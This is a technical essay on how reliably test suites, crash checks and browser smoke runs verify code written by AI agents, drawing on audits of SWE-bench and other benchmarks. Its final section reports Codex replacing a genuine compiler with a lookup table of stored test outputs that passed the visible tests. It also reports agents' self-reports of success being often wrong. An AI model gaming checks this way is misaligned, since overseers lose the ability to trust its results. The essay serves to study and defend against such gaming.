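P(correct | pass) = c(1 − r) / [ c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a ]
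```

The fraction is the share of all patches that are correct and pass, divided by the share of all patches that pass, including wrong ones.

Suppose a test suite passes 98% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones, and 60% of an agent's patches are correct. Out of 1,000 patches, 588 of the 600 correct ones pass, as do 100 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 85% of the 688 passing patches are correct. On harder tasks, where only 30% of the agent's patches are correct, the same suite would pass 294 correct patches and 175 wrong ones, so only about 63% of the passing patches would be correct.

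This is a problem for anyone who sets up a gate on routine tasks and then gives the agent difficult ones. The gate looked reliable on the routine tasks because the agent was rarely wrong, and it becomes less reliable on the difficult ones, where the team depends on it more.

Reducing false accepts helps most. If the suite passed only 5% of wrong patches, 97% of passing patches would be correct for the easier work and 89% for the harder work. Eliminating the 2% false-reject rate would change the 85% figure by less than a percentage point.

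The formula covers one attempt per task. Retries give a wrong patch more chances to pass, much as reruns give an intermittent fault more chances to go undetected. If each wrong patch independently has a 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 76%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure would usually be lower.

The audits below report the share of passing patches that are wrong, which is one minus the formula's result. This share depends on the agents as well as the tests, so it is not the suite's false accept rate.

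### Audits of SWE-bench's passing patches

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. They first ran every test file in each project, since SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. After they excluded flaky tests and tests of formatting rules, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passes. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, and a test in another file showed that the existing decoder could no longer read the result. A gate that runs the whole suite can catch errors like this without new tests.

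The researchers then looked for errors that the projects' own tests would miss. They had a language model write tests that pass on the agent's patch and fail on the developers' fix, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can still be correct, because an issue can often be solved in more than one way. Of 77 differing patches they examined by hand, 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct, and they could not decide about the other 51.

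Wang and colleagues combine both steps to estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be close to 30%. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% figure as the share of incorrect patches, but the study did not establish that this many were incorrect.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add tests to two subsets of SWE-bench and checked by hand whether each disagreement with the developers' fix exposed a real gap. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. In one, the plotting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values, and the original test removed values from both columns at once. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only one column had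 missing values.

In total they identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passing, but weak tests caused only some of these errors. The parser that reads SWE-bench's test logs mishandled tests whose entry spans two lines. For one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The list of tests a patch had to pass was therefore wrong in more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A gate that reads a structured test report, recommended in the previous section, avoids these parsing errors.

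The two audits of 2026 are larger and cover stronger agents. Li and colleagues kept a new test only if the developers' fix passed it and at least one surviving variant failed it. They also rewrote the fix without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and dropped any test that then failed, since such a test depends on how the fix is written. Their filters against this kind of overfitting removed 23% of the candidate tests. The remaining 1,014 tests rejected 329 patches from the ten best agents with public patches, or about 8.5% of those that had passed.

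Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents, or 19.8%. Their method also starts from the developers' fix and from plausible wrong variants of it, but they used the stronger GPT-5 and tried to repair tests that were too specific. Five agents appear in both audits' published rankings:

| Agent | Original score | Li and colleagues | Yu, Cao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
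| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The second set of tests lowered the same agents' scores by about two to two and a half times as many points. Either Li and colleagues missed many wrong patches, or Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected many correct ones, and there is evidence for both.

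Li and colleagues almost certainly missed some wrong patches. When they ran UTBoost on the same patches, it rejected 129, only 14 of which were among the 329 that their own method rejected. If all the rejections were right, the two methods together found 444 wrong patches, or 11.5% of those that had passed. The small overlap suggests that a third method would find more.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Nearly half contained faulty logic, and another third handled the main case but missed edge cases. But the published categories are all kinds of error, so the sorting doesn't show how many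 patches were wrongly rejected.

Li and colleagues asked that question about 66 of their rejections and found one ambiguous case. In both audits, the people who judged the rejections had also built the method, so a review by outsiders would be stronger evidence. On present evidence, about one in ten passing patches on SWE-bench Verified is clearly wrong, and the share of wrong patches could be as high as one in five under a stricter reading of the task.

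Harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated their audit on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent scored 45.9% at the time. The average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Security fixes that only stop the crash

A security bug report often includes a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. Rerunning this input tests whether a fix stops the crash, which any correct fix must do, but an agent can stop the crash without repairing its cause.

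PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second endpoint is an empty array, once crashed because PHP treated both arguments as text when neither was. The developers corrected the faulty condition. An automatically generated patch instead made PHP raise an error whenever either argument at that point in the code was not text. The patch stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but it broke `range(9.9, '0')`, a valid call that should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. Only the test that the developers added with their fix covers this call.

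Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens using 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with a proof of concept, the project's existing tests and the tests the developers added with the fix. They ran the proof of concept ten times on each patched program because some bugs crash the program only occasionally.

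| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests hardly helped, since about 95% or more of each model's patches passed them. The tests had also passed while the bug was in the code, so they evidently did not cover this behaviour.

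These counts show how a check can get worse at catching wrong patches even as a pass becomes better evidence that a patch is right. If we treat the developers' new tests as the truth, 63 of Sonnet 4.0's patches were wrong and 38 of those stopped the crash, so the crash check had a false accept rate of 60%. Opus 4.7 had only 44 wrong patches, but 33 of them stopped the crash, a rate of 75%. A crash-stopping patch from Opus 4.7 was still more likely to be right, because the model wrote more correct patches.

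Giving a model more information about a check can also raise its pass rate on that check more than it improves the patches. When Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the proof-of-concept source code for the Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at Northwestern University, tested three repair systems on 209 other vulnerabilities. Over 40% of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new tests. Of the patches that passed the new tests, the researchers judged over 70% equivalent to the developers' fixes. Some of the rest had problems such as poor performance.

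A patch that fails the developers' tests may still fix the vulnerability. The `range()` patch removed the crash but broke a feature. Some correct patches may also fail because the tests require a particular design, so the true share of wrong patches could be lower than the table's figures.

Scores on the weaker kind of check are close to 100%. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older set of C and C++ vulnerabilities. It warns that the model may remember the published fixes, and that a patch can pass the test on the single crash input without fixing the bug, or while breaking normal functionality.

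### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI has looked mainly at the opposite error, where correct code fails the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks.

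In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a solution that gives the function any other name fails before any assertion runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't ask for. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

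The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and flawed tests are one reason a task can be difficult. These flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The 362 tasks outside the difficult group may also contain flaws, but probably at a lower rate.

Later in 2026 OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with investigating agents judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which includes tests that are too strict, tests that are too weak, and descriptions that omit requirements or mislead.

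The weak tests were the smaller group. They were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. These figures don't necessarily contradict the large drop that Yu, Cao and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, because OpenAI asked whether a task was broken, while Yu, Cao and colleagues asked whether at least one accepted patch could be shown to be wrong. A generally reasonable test suite can still accept a wrong patch.

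A correct patch can also fail because of the checking procedure. Claude Code correctly fixed a security bug in the Go web framework Fiber and extended an existing test to cover it. The developers' new test changed the same lines. Le and colleagues' evaluator could not merge the two changes, so it left out the developers' test and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the new tests, and they recommend reporting a failed merge as a pipeline error.

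False rejects barely affected the worked example because the invented rate was only 2%. If a stricter suite rejected 60% of correct patches and the other rates stayed the same, only 71% of passing patches would be correct, and more than half of the failing patches would be correct too. An agent may then damage a correct patch while trying to make the test pass.

Anyone who strengthens a test suite risks adding tests for behavior nobody requested. One Django task asks for the database password to be passed to the PostgreSQL client through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, and 25 patches that had previously passed now failed. They count these patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a strict reader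 could say the new test checks for something nobody requested. The original suite was wrong to accept the 25 patches only if a competent developer should have inferred the need to handle such passwords; otherwise, the new test is wrong to reject them.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers decide what a project accepts, so their judgement is another way to audit the tests. In one experiment, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each patch. They reviewed each one as they would any pull request, except that they ignored missing tests.

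Maintainers can disagree about good code too, so the experimenters mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, the experimenters divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

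Only some of the rejected patches were functionally wrong. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are false accepts, since tests of behaviour don't measure code quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches the maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

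The experimenters are cautious about what the gap means. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and reviewed old issues, some of which they may have recognized. The experiment covers only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested.

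The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and would have merged a failing patch in only one task. This looks much better for the tests than OpenAI's audit does, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, and many of the patches that fail such tests are wrong anyway.

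## What does a browser smoke run show, and what does it miss?

A passing browser smoke run shows that one path through a web application worked once, for one user. The value of the pass depends heavily on where the script's checks end. If they end at a success message, an application that shows the message without saving any data will still pass.

### A scripted run, step by step

Suppose an agent has built a to-do app, and a gate must check that a user can add a task. The gate can use Playwright, a Microsoft library that lets a program operate a real browser.

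The gate installs the application's libraries, builds the application and starts its server. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs commands such as `npm install` and `npm run dev` before each test session and shuts the server down afterwards, even if the session is interrupted. `npm run dev` usually starts a development server, which can behave differently from the build that users get, so a gate that checks a release should start the production build instead.

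A server keeps running, so the gate can't wait for its exit code. Instead, the gate requests the start page repeatedly until the server answers or a time limit passes. A fixed pause would be too short on a busy machine and longer than necessary on a fast one. The gate must also ensure that the answer comes from the new code. If a server from an earlier attempt still occupies the same port, the script tests the old version. Playwright's option to reuse a running server saves developers time but should be off in a gate.

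Then the script opens the page and does what a user would do:

```
test('a new task survives a reload', async ({ page }) => {
  const problems = [];
  page.on('pageerror', e => problems.push(e.message));
  page.on('console', m => {
    if (m.type() === 'error') problems.push(m.text());
  });
  page.on('requestfailed', r => problems.push(r.url()));
  page.on('response', r => {
    if (r.status() >= 400) problems.push(r.url());
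  });

  await page.goto('/');
  await page.getByLabel('New task').fill('Buy milk');
  await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' }).click();
  await expect(page.getByText('Task saved')).toBeVisible();

  await page.reload();
  await expect(page.getByText('Buy milk')).toBeVisible();
  expect(problems).toEqual([]);
});
```

The `page.on` lines collect problems that a user might not see, such as uncaught errors in the page's code, error messages in the browser's console and requests that got no reply. The script checks for error statuses separately because Playwright doesn't count a request as failed if the server replies, even if the reply is "500 Internal Server Error".

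The `toBeVisible` lines are assertions about the page. Playwright rechecks them for up to five seconds by default, so an assertion still passes if the message it checks for takes two seconds to appear.

When the run ends, Playwright exits with code 0 if every test passed and 1 if any failed. If the project allows retries, Playwright labels a test that fails and then passes "flaky" and still exits with 0 by default. The risks of rerunning until something passes therefore apply here too. The gate then stops the server and stores the console messages and a screenshot with the verdict.

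### How much each check establishes

Suppose the Save button's code adds the task to the list on the screen and displays "Task saved", but never sends the task to the server.

A response from the server, even an error page, shows only that some program has started and is listening. A rendered page is better evidence, since the browser has loaded and run the application's code, but the controls may still not work. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rendering-in-the-Loop* that methods built around screenshots produce pages that look plausible but break in use. When they generated web pages as training data, they replayed each page's intended interactions in a browser and had to discard roughly a third of the pages.

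Clicking Save runs the button's own code. In the example, the click seems to work, because the task appears in the list with the message above it. The console shows no errors and no request fails, because the application never sends one. Reloading the page is the first check that reveals the fault. The browser discards what it was displaying and requests the list from the server, and the list comes back without "Buy milk".

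The script could catch the fault slightly earlier by checking that the click sends a request to the server. That check would still pass if the server accepted the task and then dropped it, so reloading the page is the better test.

Reloading the page doesn't reveal every version of the fault. The application might store the task in the browser, where the user's other devices can't read it, or in the server's memory, which a restart erases.

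| Check | Nothing stored | Stored only in the browser | Stored only in the server's memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server answers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The page renders | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "Task saved" appears | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The task is there after a reload | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A fresh browser, signed in as the same user, shows the task | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A fresh browser shows the task after a server restart | Fail | Fail | Fail |

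Whether the middle column describes a fault depends on the requirement, since a simple to-do list may keep its data in the browser by design. A smoke run can show that the application meets a requirement only if the script contains an assertion for it. For example, if tasks must also be sorted by due date, none of the checks in the table would detect a wrong order.

The reload check can also give the wrong result if the database isn't empty at the start. Suppose a correct version ran yesterday and left "Buy milk" behind. If today's version has the broken Save button, the page still shows yesterday's task after the reload, so the script passes. If today's version is correct, the page shows the task twice, and Playwright reports an error because the script's description matches two elements. Resetting the database before each run prevents both problems, as does using a different task name for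 each run.

*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns plain-language instructions into Playwright scripts and tries each step as it goes. If a step fails, the system can close a menu or clear a form and try again, but it treats saving, submitting and paying as irreversible and makes a new plan instead of trying to undo them.

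An agent that writes its own smoke run may well check nothing beyond the success message. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write browser tests for 101 web applications from their descriptions. By another model's count, the generated tests covered 575 of the 647 tests (89%) that people had written for the same applications. The missed tests often checked secondary outcomes that the description didn't spell out, such as whether an update persists.

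### What the script never tries

A browser script tests only the path its author thought of. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meeting-room booking system that must not let two people reserve the same room for overlapping times. A script that makes one booking passes whether or not the application enforces this rule.

Permission bugs are easy to miss for a similar reason. A script that signs in as Anna can confirm that she sees her own tasks, but not that Ben can't see them. For that, the script needs a second browser session, signed in as Ben, and an assertion that Anna's tasks are absent from his list. That assertion also passes on a page that hasn't finished loading, so the script must first wait for something that should be there, such as one of Ben's own tasks.

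A browser smoke run can pass when the server's responses are fake. Playwright can intercept a page's requests and return prepared responses, which makes tests fast and repeatable, but the run then checks the page against the test writer's assumptions about the server. Sometimes this is unavoidable, since a test shouldn't charge a real credit card. Hong and colleagues replaced real shopping transactions with mock ones because their framework couldn't support outside services. An agent can also leave fake data in the application itself, such as a fixed list of sample orders where there should be a database query. A script that checks only that some orders appear will still pass. Creating an order with an unusual value and reading it back from a fresh session would reveal the fake data.

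Layout faults often get through as well. Playwright counts an element as visible if it takes up space on the page and its style doesn't set it to hidden. White text on a white background passes, and so does a message that another element covers. But Playwright won't click a button if another element covers it. Comparing screenshots with stored copies catches more layout faults, but a new font or a changed date can make a correct page fail.

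Finally, the script clicks once and waits for a response from a nearby server. Some users double-click, which creates two tasks if the application doesn't guard against it. Some also have slow connections, and a page that loads its data in the wrong order may show them an empty list. A smoke run can click twice or slow the network, but each variation adds time and another possible cause of failure.

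### Why a working application can fail

The example script looks for a button named "Save". If the agent called it "Add task", the click times out and the gate rejects a working application.

Scripts that find elements by their position are even more fragile. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) contains a conventional test that reaches one link through 14 nested page elements. Adding a box around the page's content would break the test.

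The gate's author can avoid most of this by putting the names of the fields and buttons in the agent's instructions. Otherwise the smoke run has the same flaw as the SWE-bench tests that import a function the task description never mentions.

Slow loading is the other common cause. Mittal and Sharma (2026), in *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic*, a post on GitHub's blog, describe a run that passes on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday with no change to the code, because network lag keeps a loading screen up for a few extra seconds. Playwright's rechecking prevents many of these failures, but every wait has a time limit, and a page that loads too slowly can still exceed it.

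The list of collected problems can also cause false rejects. In a sandbox without internet access, a font or visitor counter from another site fails to load on every run and gets listed as a problem. The gate needs a short list of errors to ignore, and somebody should write it before the candidate fails.

### Letting a model operate the browser

Whoever writes a fixed script has to know what the page will look like. When an agent builds a whole application from a description, nobody knows this in advance, and two attempts at the same task can produce different menus and labels. Several research groups therefore use a model to operate the browser and judge whether the application passed.

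In the system built by Liang and colleagues, the model receives a plain-language test with steps and an expected outcome, along with the page's accessibility tree, a structured description of text and controls that browsers provide for screen readers. The model outputs either the next Playwright command or a verdict of pass, fail or partial. The system runs the command, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. If the model reaches its step limit without a verdict, the test fails.

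To measure this tester's reliability, the researchers wrote ten toy applications and made a copy of each with one fault, such as a calculator that subtracts when it should add. The tester correctly failed the broken copies in all 20 checks, but it also wrongly failed the correct versions in 5 of 20. In three of those five checks, it had written a command that matched nothing on the page. For example, it looked for the text "Add" when the calculator's button was labelled "+". In the other two, it failed the application over small differences, such as a confirmation message worded differently from the test's.

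Twenty correct verdicts on simple faults are encouraging, but the true rate of false accepts could still be as high as 14%. Faults in a real application are also usually harder to see than a missing button.

Liang and colleagues call the imbalance desirable, because a false reject causes only an unnecessary round of repairs while a false accept lets a fault through. Their later experiment gives a reason to doubt that false rejects are so harmless. When Qwen3.5, a weaker model, tested the applications it was building, it often reported its own mistakes as faults in the application. In one case, the same faulty command used up all five repair rounds.

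The researchers then kept Qwen3.5 as the programmer and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the tester. The share of test runs that ended in a fail fell from 56.2% to 21.3%, and the share of abandoned features fell from 48.8% to 12.1%. With its own feedback on the whole project, Qwen3.5 scored 70.6%, less than the 75.0% without any browser testing, although the margins of error overlap widely. With Sonnet's feedback it scored 81.8%.

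The feedback seems to help a good deal when the tester is capable. Sonnet's applications scored 67.8% without browser feedback and 91.5% when Sonnet could start the application and run the tests at any point. But Sonnet also did the final scoring, so part of the gain may come from pages that suit the way Sonnet reads them. A human check of the finished applications would help settle this.

### Looking for faults without a script

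Liang and colleagues gave their tester a specific test to carry out. The results are much worse when the model also has to decide what to test.

Kong and colleagues built 100 web applications with Lovable, a commercial tool that generates websites from descriptions. Human annotators wrote a checklist for each application, ran through it by hand and recorded which items failed. If an application had too few faults, they revised it until it had enough. Ten models then received the original descriptions, wrote their own checklists and tested the applications with Playwright.

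The best model, GPT-5.1, found a third of the recorded defects on average, and only about a quarter of the failures it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 26.4%. No model's checklist covered more than 66% of the human one. The models covered 76% to 83% of the functions that the description named, but only 40% to 54% of the constraints, the category that includes double bookings.

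The agents judged results poorly even when they tested the right thing. They mistook slow rendering for broken features, and they tended to assume that a feature worked unless they saw clear evidence of a fault. They did considerably better when given the human checklist. GPT-5.1 then found 63.4% of the defects, and 61.0% of the failures reported by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the more cautious tester, were real.

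The scoring excludes genuine faults outside the human checklist, so the models may have been somewhat better than these figures suggest. Still, the checklist has a large effect, which fits what Liang and colleagues found with specific tests. People who want a model to test a web application should probably write down what it must check.

Hong and colleagues gave 17 newer models a similar task on 102 applications that Claude Code had written. The models got a short project document but no checklist. They wrote Playwright code, looked at the results and reported a list of bugs. The main score for each application is the share of its known bugs that the model found. If an application has no known bugs, the model gets full marks for reporting none and zero otherwise.

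Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 42.57 out of 100. The published rates imply that 79 of the applications had known bugs and 23 had none, so a tester that reported nothing would have scored about 22.5. Five of the 17 models scored lower.

A gate needs only a yes or no for each application. Opus 4.7 was right about 85 of the 102 applications, only six more than a gate that rejected everything. It looks better at this task because it rejected 74 of the 79 faulty applications, but it also rejected 12 of the 23 clean ones. Some of the "clean" applications may contain undiscovered bugs, which would make the model look worse than it is. The researchers acknowledge that their list of bugs is incomplete, and their own tool kept finding bugs that human testers had missed.

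In the same experiment, Opus 4.7 still scored 35.87 when it reviewed the source code without running anything, but on average only about a tenth of the bugs it reported matched known ones, compared with 38% when it used Playwright to test in a browser. Its score fell to 32.94 when it had to use the mouse and keyboard like a person, because it had trouble finding the right place on the screen.

These numbers may not stay current for long. GPT-5.5 scored 39.41 on this benchmark, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4.

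### The same test, run twice

A model can also give different verdicts on the same page. Salva and Taguelmimt tested this with eight open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, running each plain-language test 20 times. One assertion was that the term "Course" is present four times. Some models interpreted this as exactly four times and others as at least four, and the same model's interpretation could change between runs.

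Only the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, passed the researchers' threshold of 93.32% accuracy on every kind of step, with averages of 98% or more. The threshold comes from Six Sigma, an industrial quality-control method, and is lenient for tests with many steps. If each step of a ten-step test succeeds independently with a probability of 93.32%, all ten succeed only about half the time. At 98% per step, all ten succeed 82% of the time. Larger commercial models would probably do better than most of these eight, but their errors would also compound over the steps of a test.

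Qwen 3 14B was highly predictable in these tests, but on some of them it was predictably wrong.

Salva and Taguelmimt reduce the model's role where they can. Before each click, their program uses a fixed rule to check whether the page contains the right kind of element, and it calls the model only if the rule isn't satisfied. It handles simple assertions the same way. This makes many passes repeatable, but the model can still overrule a failed check. A gate would be safer if it used the model only for assertions that have no rule.

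Their program has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a step that the tester can't carry out or that doesn't change the page. This separates the tester's mistakes from failed assertions, a distinction that would have helped Qwen3.5 in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. But a Save button that does nothing also leaves the page unchanged, so a real defect can get an "inconclusive" verdict. That verdict should therefore block the change, and somebody should look at the recording.

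### Keeping the model out of the verdict

In another approach, a model writes the test but does not judge the result. Dhulipala and colleagues have a model produce a script that developers can read, correct and replay. Changes to the page can still break the script, but it carries out an instruction such as "four times" the same way on every run. A script can also reach the wrong page without crashing and keep passing, so their system has a model check, during script generation, whether the final page fits the purpose of the test. A developer who adopts such a script should also run it once against a deliberately broken version of the application to confirm that it can fail.

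*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses fixed scripts to judge an agent's work and a model to diagnose failures. It was tested on Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, in which Playwright tests decide whether the agent may go on to the next task. When an agent fails, a second model writes a browser script and a terminal script to find out why. The scripts run once, in about 15 seconds, and the agent receives the raw readings. For a layout fault, a reading might show that the page's `flex-wrap` style is `wrap`, when the test expects `wrap-reverse`.

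The agent receives these readings without a model interpreting them first. In an earlier version, a model summarized them, and its summaries for a calculator project reported a false page title, "Blog", and server errors that had never happened. The agent had completed 11 of that project's 20 tasks on the first attempt, but it completed only 4 with these summaries.

With the raw readings, the agent repaired 38 of the 66 tasks it retried (57.6%), compared with 45.1% in the same kinds of project when it had only the test errors. This suggests that the readings help, but with only 66 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 69%, and the 45.1% is uncertain too. The share of all 1,000 tasks completed rose from 26.6% to 28.1%.

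GLM-5, a stronger coding model, completed 37.7% of tasks with the extra readings and 44.5% without them. Yang and colleagues note that this drop is within the normal variation between runs. Some diagnostic scripts inspected the wrong address, and others found a symptom but pointed the agent to working code.

Two graduate students also inspected the pages and wrote feedback in place of the scripts. The agent repaired 62% of the failed tasks with one student's feedback and 44% with the other's, which included remarks such as "I think it's fine". Two people and a handful of simple projects can't establish that the scripts are as good as human testers, but they show how much human feedback varies.

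### When several paths are right

A model that operates an application may open a menu in one run and use a keyboard shortcut in the next. Both runs can be correct, but a script that expects a fixed sequence of screens will reject one of them. Mittal and Sharma propose learning from examples which screens matter.

The method starts with 2 to 10 recordings of successful runs. It merges equivalent screens, using quick image comparisons first and a model only for doubtful cases, such as whether a changed timestamp matters. The result is a graph of all the recorded paths. It then looks for screens that every path to the goal passes through, which compiler engineers call dominators. For example, every run of a search must pass through the search dialog, but a loading screen that fast runs skip is optional. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential screens in the right order, whatever else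 happens in between. If it fails, the report shows which screen was missing.

Mittal and Sharma tested this on an agent that operates the code editor VS Code, and compared it with the agent's own report of whether it had succeeded. The graph separated successful from failed runs with 100% accuracy, while the agent's reports were right 82.2% of the time. Their post doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to know how reliable the perfect score is. The method was less good at telling an agent's mistake from a fault in the product, with an F1 score of 52.2%, compared with 0% for the agent's own reports.

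With so few recordings, an optional screen can look essential by chance. A loading screen that appears in 80% of runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all of three recordings, and the gate would then reject a run that loads too fast to show it. With ten recordings, the chance is 11%. The method checks only the order of the screens, so it can't yet detect a loading screen that stays up too long.

More recordings wouldn't help with the to-do application if every recorded run ends at "Task saved", because the version that stores nothing goes through the same screens as a working one and gets the same verdict. Someone still has to decide that a successful run includes reloading the page and checking that the task is still there.

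## What is a pass worth when the agent can see, write or edit the tests?

Wrong code would probably fail a test, so a pass is evidence that the code is right. The audits of SWE-bench measured how well this holds for tests that the agents could not see. In everyday work, an agent can usually see the tests, write some of them and change any file in the project. Each of these can raise the false accept rate, *a* in the earlier formula, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

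### Fitting the code to visible tests

An agent that runs the tests fixes the failures they reveal, but it gets no such signal about behaviour the tests don't cover. The tested parts therefore improve from round to round while the rest may not, and the final program can pass every test and still barely work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by giving coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. An average of 93 more tests stay hidden and combine the same features. For an SQL database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A hidden test joins two tables, groups the result by a joined column and then filters the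 groups. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search procedure. The gap tended to be larger for weaker models and larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines.

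| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A genuine C compiler by Codex, later discarded | 53% | 43% |
| A lookup table by Codex in place of a C compiler | 97% | 0% |
| An SQL database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The lookup table is the most blatant case. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up the program it receives and produces code that prints the stored answer. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler, but the search procedure dropped it because the lookup table passed more visible tests. A gate that ranked candidates by the same tests would also have selected the lookup table.

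The database failure is more typical. The agent wrote separate routines for joining, grouping and filtering, and each passed its own tests. But the routines share no record of which columns exist, so the grouping routine can't find a column that the join just added. Zhao and colleagues see no deliberate exploit here and found such exploits rare overall.

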